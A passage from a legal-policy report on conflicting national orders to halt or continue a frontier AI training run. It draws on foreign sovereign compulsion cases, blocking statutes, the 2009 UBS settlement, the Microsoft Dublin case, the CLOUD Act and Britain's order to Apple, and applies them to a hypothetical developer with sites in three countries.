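American courts had disagreed about how far to trust such statements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Who Interprets Foreign Law in U.S. Federal Courts?*, some checked a foreign government's account of its law against other evidence, while others adopted it with little analysis. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York held that it had to accept any reasonable account, and threw out the vitamin judgment. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Animal Science v. Hebei Welcome* (2018). Judges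 must consider the foreign government's account carefully, but they do not have to accept it. They should look at:

- how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is
- its context and purpose
- how transparent the foreign legal system is
- the role and authority of the official or body making it
- whether it matches the government's earlier positions.

The appeals court then examined Chinese law for itself and dismissed the case again, in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2021). It considered what Chinese law required on its face, not how severely China would have punished disobedience. It found a true conflict between Chinese and US law, then weighed other factors. Several favored dismissal. The companies were Chinese and had acted in China, Chinese officials had objected strongly, and the United States would expect the same respect for an American company acting under US orders.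 The foreseeable harm to American buyers counted against dismissal but did not outweigh these factors.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, by a former Supreme Court clerk who worked on *Hartford Fire*, argues that the appeals court misread that decision in its 2021 ruling. On his reading, a company should have to prove that it faced severe foreign sanctions and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict, and the vitamin makers proved neither. He also notes that in 2004 the Supreme Court called case-by-case weighing "too complex to prove workable". The Supreme Court declined to review the 2021 ruling, so that ruling remains good law in New York, but a developer would be wise to prepare for the stricter test.

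### The English approach

English judges also weigh foreign illegality rather than treating it as an automatic excuse. The leading modern case is *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2019. The UK Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, and the bank sued for damages after the Supreme Court quashed the restriction. The Treasury sought unredacted customer records, but the bank objected that disclosing them would be a crime in Iran.

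The English Court of Appeal upheld an order to disclose documents. An English court can make such an order even if obeying it would break the criminal law of the party's home country, but should not do so lightly. The judge must weigh the actual risk of prosecution abroad against the importance of the documents to a fair trial. A theoretical offense that nobody prosecutes carries little weight, and even a real risk is not decisive. The judge can reduce the risk by limiting who sees the documents. The foreign state may also take comity into account when deciding whether to prosecute.

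A company resisting disclosure therefore needs evidence of how the foreign law works in practice, such as past prosecutions or a specific warning from officials. It would have less chance to make this argument against a halt order, because a minister would issue the order before any judge saw the case. The company could ask for judicial review and argue that the minister had ignored the foreign penalties, but the court would decide only whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the run should stop.

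### Blocking statutes

The French law in *Aérospatiale* is a blocking statute, but it restricts only the sharing of evidence. Others cover business decisions more generally, so they are more relevant to a halt order.

The European Union's Regulation 2271/96 forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are US sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. EU companies can also recover losses that the listed laws cause them.

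The EU Court of Justice interpreted this prohibition in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, had ended its phone and internet contracts with an Iranian bank shortly after the US imposed sanctions on the bank. The court held that the prohibition applies even if no US official has ordered the company to do anything. A company can normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason. A national court can cancel the termination unless that would harm the company disproportionately. In deciding this, it should consider whether the company applied for permission to comply.

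The regulation would not currently block a US order like the one to Anthropic, because its annex does not list American export control law. The Commission can add laws to the annex, though the European Parliament and member states can object. When it added the Iran sanctions in 2018, the change took two months to come into force, about as long as the example company needs to finish its run.

**The United Kingdom.** The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 is more flexible because it has no fixed list of foreign laws. A minister can act when another country's measures for controlling international trade apply to conduct outside that country and threaten British trading interests. The minister can then forbid people who do business in the UK from complying with those measures. Britain used this law during the 1982 pipeline dispute. A US ban on exporting model access would fit the wording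 well, but a ban on dangerous research might not count as a measure for controlling trade. Anyone who disobeys the minister can be fined but not imprisoned.

China's Ministry of Commerce issued rules in January 2021 on foreign measures that unjustifiably stop Chinese people and companies from doing normal business with a third country. Those affected must report the measure within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance, though companies can apply for an exemption. The broader Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organization or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese citizens and organizations, and it lets the victims sue. Regulations in March 2025 added detail on how officials should apply the law. If the US government ordered a developer to cut off Chinese users, a subsidiary in Shanghai that helped could therefore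 face a claim in a Chinese court.

### How a state can create a true conflict on purpose

A government can create a true conflict by requiring what its law previously only permitted. If the US orders the example company to stop everywhere and British law has no rule on the matter, there is no true conflict. But if a British minister then forbids the subsidiary to comply with the US order, stopping may become an offense within a day.

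A ban on complying may not keep the run going, though, because a company may be free to stop for its own reasons, as Telekom Deutschland's case shows. The subsidiary might argue that the run had become too expensive, although few judges would believe it if it shut down the machines an hour after the US order arrived. A state that wants the work to continue would do better to order it directly, as France did when it requisitioned Dresser France's compressors.

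Courts can also create a conflict. In 1952 a US judge ordered ICI, a British chemical company, to give up rights in certain British patents. An English court forbade this because ICI had already promised licenses to another British firm. ICI escaped American penalties because the US judgment included an exception for obeying another country's law. A government drafting a halt order could include the same exception, but other states could then defeat the order by forbidding developers to comply.

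An American judge might be skeptical of a conflict that was created deliberately. In *Aérospatiale*, the Supreme Court quoted the view that blocking statutes that obstruct evidence deserve less deference than ordinary foreign laws. The judge would also consider whether the foreign state enforces its prohibition. France, for example, has very rarely prosecuted anyone under its 1980 blocking statute. A company that asked for the blocking order would have trouble proving good faith. If officials explained the order only after a lawsuit began, the considerations in *Animal Science* would give the judge reason to be cautious about their explanation.

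### Testing the rules on the example company

**If the UK orders a halt and the US merely permits the run,** the subsidiary has to stop, because no American law requires it to keep training and it can obey both countries. This is true even if the White House has praised the project or urged developers to move faster. The London reinsurers relied on this kind of permission and lost.

Even if the UK order claimed to cover the whole group, there would be no true conflict, because the parent could shut down everywhere without breaking American law.

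Suppose the UK bars the subsidiary from using its staff, machines or copy of the weights in the run, while the US orders the parent to deliver the finished model for defense use.

The deadline determines whether there is a true conflict. The American and Norwegian sites can finish in about 86 days, so the parent could meet a 90-day deadline without the UK site. With a 60-day deadline, it would have to replace the missing 30% of capacity almost at once. A judge would expect it to look for spare chips before claiming that compliance was impossible. If it found none, there would be a true conflict, and the judge might adapt the five factors from *Aérospatiale*:

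- **Importance.** The model is the whole purpose of the US order, while a document is usually one piece of evidence among many. This favors Washington.
- **Specificity.** The order names one model and one date, which also favors Washington. A demand for all the subsidiary's research would be harder to defend.
- **Origin.** Half the run and the parent company are in the United States, but the London researchers may have designed the model. This factor favors Washington slightly.
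- **Alternatives.** The government could accept the latest checkpoint, wait another 26 days or use a competitor's model. This is the parent's best argument, unless officials can show that the delay itself is dangerous.
- **National interests.** Britain fears a catastrophe, and the United States wants the model for its defense. An American judge is unlikely to rule that the American interest matters less.

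The additional factors in the *Vitamin C* ruling help the parent less than they helped the vitamin makers. The parent is an American company doing most of the relevant work in the United States, and a US court could easily collect a fine from it. Reciprocity does favor the parent, since Washington would want British courts to respect an American halt. Britain would certainly protest, but the US government would presumably have expected that when it issued the order.

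Foreign sovereign compulsion might excuse the subsidiary's failure to contribute, because the UK had forbidden it to work. It would not excuse the parent for stopping its American machines, which the UK order did not cover. The US court would most likely uphold the delivery order but reduce the penalty for lateness. To get that reduction, the parent should immediately ask British ministers for an exemption, hand over the latest checkpoint, and keep the other sites running.

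Pointing to the US order would not help the subsidiary in London either. The penalties under that order would fall on the parent, so the subsidiary's directors could not easily claim that they risked punishment themselves. Each court would probably uphold its own government's order. The UK site would stay closed, and the parent would deliver the model about 26 days late.

### Why these rules may not help in an emergency

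These cases take far too long to resolve a dispute over a halt order. The vitamin litigation lasted 16 years, and the Swiss company's claim was a decade old when it reached the Supreme Court. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A developer could ask a judge to suspend an order while the case continued, but the judge would have to decide within days, perhaps without seeing the classified evidence behind the order.

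The company's opponent would also be different, because it would face the government instead of a private plaintiff. Private plaintiffs brought the vitamin and oil cases, and the judges worried that enforcing their claims might damage foreign relations. In the vitamin case the State Department had expressed no view, which left the judges "somewhat in the dark". When the president or a cabinet secretary issues the order, a court will tend to assume that the government has already considered the harm to foreign relations. The 2009 dispute over UBS's client names is a partial exception, because the US and Swiss governments negotiated a settlement.

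National security concerns can make a court less forgiving even when a company has behaved well. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt orders, with fines of $50,000 a day, against three Chinese banks that had withheld records from an investigation into North Korean finance. The banks had tried in good faith to get the Chinese government's permission, according to the American Law Institute's *DC Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th*. But the judges thought the sanctions were especially justified because the banks' refusal had severely harmed a national security investigation.

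Congress could limit judges' discretion further. The Delaware judge in the oil case interpreted antitrust law as not covering conduct that a foreign state had compelled. In recent decades the Supreme Court has preferred to ask whether Congress meant a particular law to apply abroad. If Congress passed a halt law that clearly covered foreign subsidiaries, whatever their local law required, an American judge would have little basis for inferring an exception.

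The remedies don't suit a training run either. If a company withholds a document, the judge can assume it contained something damaging and continue with the trial. A court has no comparable remedy if a company finishes a model that one government considers catastrophic, or deletes weights that another government wanted to keep. The court could punish the company afterward, and might reduce the fine because the company had faced an impossible choice, but it could not undo the training or the deletion.

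## How did the 2009 conflict over UBS client names end?

The Swiss and US governments settled the conflict in August 2009. Switzerland agreed to examine about 4,450 UBS accounts under an existing tax treaty, and the United States dropped a lawsuit seeking the names of up to 52,000 American customers. No court decided whether American or Swiss law took precedence. Switzerland had released a first set of names in February because US prosecutors were about to bring criminal charges that might have destroyed the bank.

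### Why UBS could not obey both countries

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, had agreed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to report American clients who held US securities. Some of its bankers got around this by helping clients move money into accounts in the names of offshore companies. The US Justice Department began investigating in 2007, using information from Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker. In July 2008 the IRS served UBS with a "John Doe" summons, which demands records about taxpayers whose names the agency does not yet know.

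UBS kept the records in Switzerland, where handing them over was a crime. Swiss banking law protected customers' secrets, and the penal code barred anyone from gathering evidence for a foreign state outside official channels. The tax treaty provided an official channel, but only for "tax fraud or the like". Swiss law treats forging documents to avoid tax as the crime of fraud, but simply failing to declare income as a minor offense. A UBS client could therefore have broken American law without giving the IRS a clear right to his name.

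### The first 255 names

The treaty procedure was slow. Swiss officials had received about three requests under it in the previous few years, according to *Indirect Compellence and Institutional Change* (Überbacher and Scherer, 2019), and now had to assess several hundred clients one by one. Some clients sued to block disclosure. By December 2008 the officials had transferred no files, and the lead US prosecutor warned that the United States would indict UBS unless the names arrived within weeks.

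On February 18, 2009, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered UBS to release the data of 255 clients. FINMA used emergency powers meant to protect a bank in danger of running out of cash. UBS could then give the Americans those names under a Swiss order.

The same day, UBS entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it if the company meets their conditions. UBS admitted helping American clients hide accounts and agreed to pay $780 million. Of this, $380 million was profit from the business, and the rest covered unpaid taxes, interest, penalties and restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009) did not bind prosecutors until they had received the names. Prosecutors promised not to seek to revoke UBS's American licenses while it complied.

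This agreement did not settle the much larger civil summons. UBS could use Swiss law as a defense and appeal as far as it liked without breaching the agreement. But if it lost every appeal and still refused to hand over the records, the Justice Department could treat the refusal as a breach and revive the criminal prosecution.

### The lawsuit over 52,000 customers

The Justice Department sued the next day in Miami to enforce the summons. The accounts had held about $14.8 billion in the mid-2000s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Asks Court to Enforce Summons*. In its April 30 brief, UBS (2009) argued that complying would force its employees to commit crimes in Switzerland.

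The IRS replied that Swiss courts would probably excuse a bank that obeyed an American court order. The Government of Switzerland (2009) responded on July 7 by citing a recent case from Basel. A man detained in Germany had given the German authorities protected information to avoid a longer prison sentence, and a Swiss court convicted him anyway. UBS could hardly expect more leniency for obeying an American court order.

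The Swiss government also told the court that, if necessary, it would take "effective control" of the records and forbid UBS to comply. This was a serious threat because a US judge can use civil contempt to fine a company every day until it obeys an order, but only if it is able to obey. In the 1980s, Switzerland had confiscated documents from the commodity trader Marc Rich & Co. after an American court began penalizing the company for withholding them. The company lost its argument about Swiss law because it had earlier promised not to make it. But the appeals court ordered a hearing on whether Switzerland held the documents, since the company could not be coerced into producing papers it no longer had.

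Seizing the UBS records might have had the same effect, leaving the US with a court victory but no names. Switzerland could also use a new tax treaty as a bargaining chip. The two countries had just negotiated the treaty, which provided for wider exchange of information, and Switzerland pointed out in its filing that neither country had yet signed or ratified it.

On July 12 UBS and the US government, with Swiss support, asked the judge to pause the case. The US and Swiss governments had been negotiating since mid-June. They held six rounds of talks, each lasting several days, and signed a settlement on August 19.

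### What the governments agreed

Under the *Agreement between the United States of America and the Swiss Confederation*, the IRS would request information on about 4,450 accounts through the tax treaty. Switzerland would decide the first 500 cases within 90 days and the rest within 360 days. Clients kept their right to appeal in Swiss courts. In return, the United States would immediately drop its enforcement action in Miami and later withdraw the summons.

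The 4,450 accounts were less than a tenth of the 52,000 in the lawsuit, but the Americans expected to get many more names from the clients themselves. The IRS was offering reduced penalties to people who came forward by September 23, but not to clients already identified through the treaty request. The Swiss government's *Agreement between Switzerland and the USA concerning UBS* (2009) explains that the two sides kept the selection criteria secret for at least 90 days to help the program succeed. Clients who wanted the reduced penalties therefore had to confess before they could check whether they were on the list. The United States would withdraw the summons early if it received information on 10,000 accounts from all sources combined.

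Each government could present the agreement as a success. The Justice Department said it would receive "substantially all of the accounts of interest". Switzerland could say that no foreign court had overridden its law, because Swiss officials would make each decision under a treaty.

If the results fell well short of expectations after 370 days, either government could take "proportionate rebalancing measures". These could not impose any financial obligations, or any new non-financial ones, on UBS. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS*, the United States could still resume its action to enforce the summons.

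### The Swiss court rulings

Five months later, a UBS client won a ruling that nearly undid the settlement. On January 21, 2010, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court held that failing to declare income, or to file the form that identifies an American taxpayer, was not "tax fraud or the like", even when large sums were involved. According to the court's *Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS* (2010), the judges regarded the August agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which could not widen the tax treaty. The government could not appeal the ruling.

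The ruling blocked about 4,200 of the 4,450 cases, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *Federal Council Aims to Execute UBS Agreement with USA* (2010). The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, feared that the United States would resume the Miami lawsuit, so in March it renegotiated the agreement to give it the same legal status as the tax treaty, and asked parliament to approve it. Meanwhile, officials kept processing cases to meet the August deadline, but withheld client details from the Americans until parliament voted.

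Parliament approved the revised agreement in June, by 31 to 9 in the upper house and 81 to 61 in the lower house, with 53 abstentions in the lower house. The two houses decided not to allow a referendum. In July the Federal Administrative Court rejected another client's challenge. It held that the revised agreement would apply even if it violated the Swiss constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights, according to Tax Notes' *Swiss Court Upholds Release of UBS Client Data to U.S. Tax Authorities*. The IRS withdrew the summons for good on November 15, 2010, nearly 28 months after issuing it.

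The courts also disagreed about the first 255 names. On January 5, 2010, the Federal Administrative Court held that FINMA's order had been unlawful because the regulator should have referred the decision to the Federal Council. By then the United States had held the data for months and had successfully prosecuted at least four of the clients, so the ruling could not make the names secret again.

Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, reversed the decision in July 2011. It agreed that banking law did not authorize the release of the client names. But it held that the authorities may act without a specific law to avert a serious and imminent danger, and that FINMA had acted with the Federal Council's consent. The court's *Übergabe von Kundendaten der UBS durch die Finanzmarktaufsicht (FINMA)* (2011) says the regulator had good reason to fear that an indictment would bankrupt UBS and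 severely damage the Swiss economy.

None of these courts decided whether American or Swiss law took priority. The Miami judge never ruled on the summons, and the Swiss courts considered only what their own government was allowed to do.

### Why the threat to indict was so powerful

A US indictment can destroy a bank before any trial, even if the bank would have been acquitted. Emmenegger (2015), in *The long arm of justice*, attributes this power to international banks' dependence on the dollar-based financial system. In a shorter article, Emmenegger explains that other banks generally treat a US indictment as sufficient reason to stop dealing with the accused bank. Each expects the others to stop, so each has a reason to stop first, and the accused bank soon runs out of cash.

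Switzerland could not let this happen to UBS. Überbacher and Scherer put the bank's total commitments at more than 150% of Swiss GDP. Markets were still in crisis, and FINMA believed in February 2009 that an orderly closure was impossible. Überbacher and Scherer compare UBS to a hostage. The United States had little direct power over the Swiss government, but it could threaten a bank whose survival mattered to it.

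The Swiss threats were weaker than the American ones. Switzerland could prosecute UBS employees, seize the records and delay the new treaty. Those measures could keep the names from the IRS, but they could not protect UBS from an indictment, which only the United States could call off.

American officials told the Swiss in July 2008 that they did not want UBS to collapse either. The Justice Department later waived additional penalties because of the financial crisis, after consulting the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. An indictment could have harmed American banks as well, so the threat was partly a bluff, but the Swiss government couldn't safely test it.

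Reuter, Überbacher and Scherer (2025), in *Regulatory Territory and General Deterrence Across Borders*, studied 93 Swiss banks with American clients. After the UBS case, 42 decided to comply with US law and 51 did not. The researchers found that banks complied only if they believed they were within the reach of American regulators. In 2012 the United States indicted Wegelin, a bank founded in 1741 that had no American offices, and it closed within a year. Nearly all the remaining banks in the study then decided to comply. The United States can still put a Swiss bank out of business, as Ruehl and Aliaj (2026) show in *‘Kiss of death’*, their account of the end of MBaer, a small merchant bank in Zurich.

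### Would a dispute over a halt end the same way?

The UBS settlement was possible partly because client records are easy to divide. The governments could agree on a number of accounts, set deadlines and count the files as they arrived, and each name was useful to the IRS on its own. A partial halt may achieve much less, because if the example company switched off a tenth of its chips, its 60-day run would still finish in about 67 days.

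The judge in Miami could also pause the case without affecting the records, which would be the same in August as in June. The talks alone took about two months, long enough for the example company to finish its model. If the run continued during similar talks, the government that wanted a halt would have lost before the diplomats finished, while stopping the run would give that government its halt for as long as the talks lasted. The first argument would therefore probably be over whether to pause during the negotiations. The nearest equivalent to the Miami pause would be to stop the run at a checkpoint and save it, so that the company could resume if the halting government lost.

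A settlement of a conflict over halt orders would also need different inspections. The IRS knew that UBS had complied when it received a file, and the two governments reviewed progress only every three months. A company can obey a halt one day and break it the next, so inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously. The example company would have finished its run before a quarterly meeting took place.

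Seizure might help a government save a model, but not stop it. Swiss banks kept their client data on servers in Switzerland, so the Swiss government could realistically threaten to take control of all of it. The example company's weights are in three countries. Britain could defeat an American order to destroy every copy by seizing the one in Slough, but this would not stop the run.

A government might be able to put as much pressure on an AI developer as the United States put on UBS. Suppose the example company were British, with its own data center in Slough, and the United States wanted it to stop while Britain wanted it to continue. The United States could threaten to cut off its access to American chips, cloud services, customers and investors. For a developer that needed new chips every year and earned most of its revenue in America, this threat could be as serious in the long run as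 the threat of indictment was for UBS.

It would probably work more slowly, though. A bank can fail within days because it depends on other banks' confidence, but a developer with enough chips and cash could finish a 60-day run before an export ban or lost sales hurt it. If the developer rented American computing capacity, however, the cloud provider could switch it off within hours. Washington might also threaten the developer's bank, which could not risk losing access to dollars. Britain would have much less leverage over an American developer, unless that developer depended heavily on British customers or staff.

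Even severe pressure on a company will sway its government only if the government wants to protect the company. Switzerland released the names because losing UBS would have been worse for the country than weakening bank secrecy. France made the opposite choice in 1982, when it forced Dresser France to deliver the pipeline compressors despite the risk of American sanctions. A government that considered an AI model vital to its security might likewise accept heavy losses for the developer to get the model.

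## Does control from one country reach data and machines in another?

Control from one country often reaches data and machines in another. A government can order someone in its own territory to operate a computer abroad, and it can punish a refusal without the other country's help. Since 2018, American law has expressly required email and cloud companies to hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it. No American law applies the same rule to stopping machines, but the example company's engineers in California could shut down its Norwegian cluster remotely.

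### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York found probable cause that someone was using a Microsoft email account for drug trafficking and issued a warrant for its contents. The government served the warrant at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were in a Dublin data center run by a wholly owned subsidiary.

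Microsoft decided where to store an account based on the country the user entered when signing up, which it did not check. After moving an account to Dublin, it deleted the emails from its US servers. But staff in some of its US offices could use a database program to collect data from any Microsoft server in the world, so they could get the emails without travelling to Ireland.

The two sides disagreed about where the search would take place. The government argued that it was requiring an American company to disclose material under its control. The magistrate judge agreed, reasoning that the warrant obliged Microsoft to act only within the United States and that no American officer or Microsoft employee needed to be in Dublin. Microsoft replied that a warrant authorizes a search of a particular place, and that American warrants normally have no force abroad. The district court sided with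 the magistrate judge and, by agreement of both sides, held Microsoft in contempt so that the company could appeal.

Microsoft won its appeal in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in July 2016 (*Microsoft v. United States*). The judges began with the presumption that American statutes apply only at home unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governed the warrant, contained no such indication, as the government conceded. The judges then had to decide whether retrieving the emails from Dublin would apply the Act abroad.

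That depended on the Act's main purpose. The judges concluded that it was to protect the privacy of users' messages, and that the invasion of privacy would occur where Microsoft accessed the emails, in Dublin. If they had decided that the Act was mainly about making companies disclose information, the government would have had a stronger case, because the disclosure would happen in the United States.

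The Microsoft ruling also distinguished a customer's emails from a company's own records. The same court had earlier let a grand jury demand Marc Rich & Co.'s own business papers from Switzerland. An AI developer's model weights are its own property, so a demand for a copy stored abroad would resemble the Marc Rich case more than the Microsoft one.

One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed with the result reluctantly. In a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that he had no illusion that the result was "a rational policy outcome". He had a point, because a drug dealer could put his emails beyond the reach of an American warrant by naming a false country when he signed up for his account. Investigators would then have to ask that country's government for help under a treaty, which can take many months.

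The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft email case in February 2018 but never decided it. Howe (2018) recounts in *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot* that Congress changed the law in March and the government obtained a new warrant. In April the justices found that no live dispute remained and threw out the 2016 ruling. They did not say whether a search happens where the data is or where the company acts, a question Congress had made unnecessary for this kind of warrant.

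### How the CLOUD Act works

The US *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is located inside or outside the United States. It covers companies that offer communications, storage or computer processing to the public.

The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that, to reach data, an American court needs jurisdiction over a company that holds or controls it, regardless of who owns the data. Whether a parent company has enough control over data held by its foreign subsidiary depends on the facts, so a company can't put data out of reach just by transferring it to a separate legal entity.

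Other countries have similar rules. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties, requires each party to have the power to compel companies in its territory to produce data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The US Justice Department lists the UK and Norway among the countries that claim this power, so all three states in the example company's run accept that control can matter more than location, at least when gathering evidence.

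**Objecting to an order.** A provider can ask an American court to modify or cancel a demand for the contents of messages because of a conflict with foreign law, but the CLOUD Act's own procedure for this is narrow. The provider has 14 days to file and must reasonably believe two things:

- The customer does not live in the United States and is not a "US person", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and American corporations.
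- Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar opportunities to object.

The judge can grant the request only if disclosure would actually break the foreign law, the customer meets the first condition, and the interests of justice favor changing or canceling the order. To assess the interests of justice, the judge considers eight comity factors, where they are relevant:

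1. The interests of the United States, including those of the investigators.
2. The foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure.
3. The likelihood and severity of penalties for the provider or its employees.
4. The customer's location, nationality and connection to the United States.
5. The provider's ties to the United States.
6. How important the information is to the investigation.
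7. Whether investigators could get it in time by a less harmful route.
8. If the United States is seeking the data for another country, that country's investigative interests.

While the judge decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to produce it. If the conflicting law is that of a country without an agreement, the provider must rely on the ordinary comity test that judges developed in earlier cases.

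Under an executive agreement, each government removes the legal barriers that would stop its companies from obeying certain orders from the other. British police can then send an order straight to an American provider without going through the US government. The provider's duty to comply has to come from British law, not from the agreement itself, and Britain has to enforce it.

The orders must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or other independent authority. Britain may not use them to target Americans or anyone in the United States. The US government can declare that the agreement does not apply to a particular order.

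A provider can use the eight-factor statutory test only when the foreign government has one of these agreements. But the agreement will already have removed the conflict for the orders it covers, so the test matters mainly for orders outside it.

The US and UK signed the first such agreement in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022. In a later report to Congress, the Justice Department counted about 20,000 British orders to American providers in the first two years, nearly all for live interception, and fewer than 100 American orders to British providers. The department had expected an imbalance because American companies hold so much of the world's data. The agreement seems to work well for routine criminal investigations, where neither government objects to what the other is doing.

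### Britain's secret order to Apple

The UK's demand for access to Apple's encrypted backups was much more contentious. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to change its services so that officials can access data. Britain sent Apple one in January 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. A court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* indicates that Britain wanted to be able to access data from iCloud users anywhere in the world.

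The agreement with the United States gave Britain no basis for this demand, because the CLOUD Act does not allow such agreements to require that providers be able to decrypt data. Britain was relying on its own law and on Apple's presence in the British market.

Apple was not allowed to say it had received the notice. In February 2025 it withdrew the feature from British customers and said it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would, as Computer Weekly reported. Withdrawing the feature in one country could not satisfy the order, which applied worldwide. Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance.

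The US government then took Apple's side. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), cite a *Financial Times* report from July 2025 in which a British official described the order as something "the vice-president is very annoyed about". A month later Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order.

Britain reportedly issued a new notice that September, which covered only British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. Two senior British officials told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case in October because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

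On November 19, 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The home secretary had argued that confirming it would damage national security. The judges rejected this argument because officials had already briefed newspapers about the order. Crane (2026) adds in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that the government had also authorized Apple to brief members of the US administration. The notice's contents remain secret.

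Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that one of Apple's five grounds for challenging the order is whether the British power extends to interception outside the UK. British judges may therefore have to answer a question similar to the one the US Supreme Court avoided in 2018. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

So far, the British and American governments have settled their differences by dividing users by country. Britain kept its demand for access to British users' data and dropped its demand for Americans' data. The two governments could divide a halt on access to a finished model the same way, with each deciding for users in its own country. But a training run has no users to divide, and halting only the British part would let the other sites continue.

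The secrecy could also complicate a dispute over a halt. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter with the US government. Britain let it brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not Congress. If Britain secretly ordered the example company's subsidiary to stop, the parent would notice that the Slough machines had stopped, but the subsidiary might not be allowed to explain why. The parent would then find it difficult to ask the US government for help, or to show an American judge that it had tried to resolve the conflict.

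### From producing data to stopping machines

The CLOUD Act covers customers' communications and records, so it gives no one the power to halt computing and would not even help the government obtain the weights of an unreleased model. But its reasoning would also apply to a halt order. An engineer in California can cancel a job on a cluster in Norway, just as a Microsoft employee near Seattle could collect emails from Dublin. In both cases the government can order a person in its own country, whom it can fine or prosecute, to operate the foreign machine.

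If the president based such an order on an old statute, the company could use Microsoft's argument from 2016. It would say that shutting down a Norwegian cluster takes place in Norway, so the statute doesn't cover it unless Congress clearly indicated that the statute applies abroad. The Second Circuit's decision is no longer binding, but the presumption it applied comes from the Supreme Court and still stands. Congress could prevent this argument by writing the CLOUD Act's rule about control into a halt law.

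Stopping a machine affects the host state more than copying a file does. If Microsoft sends a copy of an email from Dublin to New York, the original stays in Dublin, but if an engineer in California shuts down a Norwegian cluster that also runs a model for Norwegian hospitals, the hospitals lose the service. Norway would therefore have a better reason to object than Ireland did.

The practical case for ignoring location is also weaker for machines than for data. The Justice Department argued that providers constantly move data between countries and split it into pieces, so investigators may not know which government to ask. A data center stays where it is, so the US government would know that the cluster was in Norway and could realistically ask the Norwegian government to close it, although this could be slow and Norway could refuse.

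### Who can switch off the example company's machines?

Suppose the US parent set up the computer accounts for the whole group and gave its own engineers access to every site.

| Site | Who can stop it remotely | Which state can close the building |
|---|---|---|
| US data centers | US staff, and London staff if the parent allows it | United States |
| Slough | US staff | United Kingdom |
| Norwegian cluster | US staff, and London staff if the parent allows it | Norway |

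If the US ordered the parent company to stop everywhere, an engineer in California would log in to the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips, and cancel the job on the Norwegian cluster. The engineer would then disable the accounts that could restart it. The owner of the building would not have to do anything.

If Norway wanted the cluster to keep running, it could send police to the building and have the owner cut the machines' connection to California. That would protect the hardware, but the company only leases capacity in Norway, so there may be nobody in the country with the code and expertise to continue the run.

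Norway could stop the cluster much more easily than it could keep it running, because the owner could cut the power whatever California wanted. Either the state where the building stands or the state where the engineers work can normally halt a site, so work can continue only if both cooperate, unless the site can run independently.

A British order would be much less effective against the US data centers than a US order would be against the Slough machines. If the London staff's accounts worked only on the Slough machines, the subsidiary could not stop the American part of the run, and a British judge could hardly punish it for failing to do so.

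The parent might have given its London staff more access than that. British engineers could be monitoring the whole run while their California colleagues slept, with permission to cancel jobs at any site if something went wrong. A British minister could then order them to stop the American machines. The run would halt, perhaps for an hour or two, until someone in California noticed, disabled the London accounts and resumed from the last checkpoint.

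The Justice Department quotes an official explanation of the Budapest Convention that describes control over data stored abroad as being able to "freely control" its production. By that standard, the London engineers would not really control the American machines, because they would have access only as long as the parent company allowed it. They might also break American computer-crime law if they used their accounts for something the parent company had forbidden.

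A British order could do lasting harm if the engineers also had permission to delete checkpoints. They could erase the American copies while staff in California were asleep, and the parent company might lose weeks of work unless it had backups they could not reach. But the US government would probably regard that as Britain destroying American property, and a minister who only wanted a pause would have little reason to risk it.

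## What did regulators do with local assets when Lehman Brothers collapsed?

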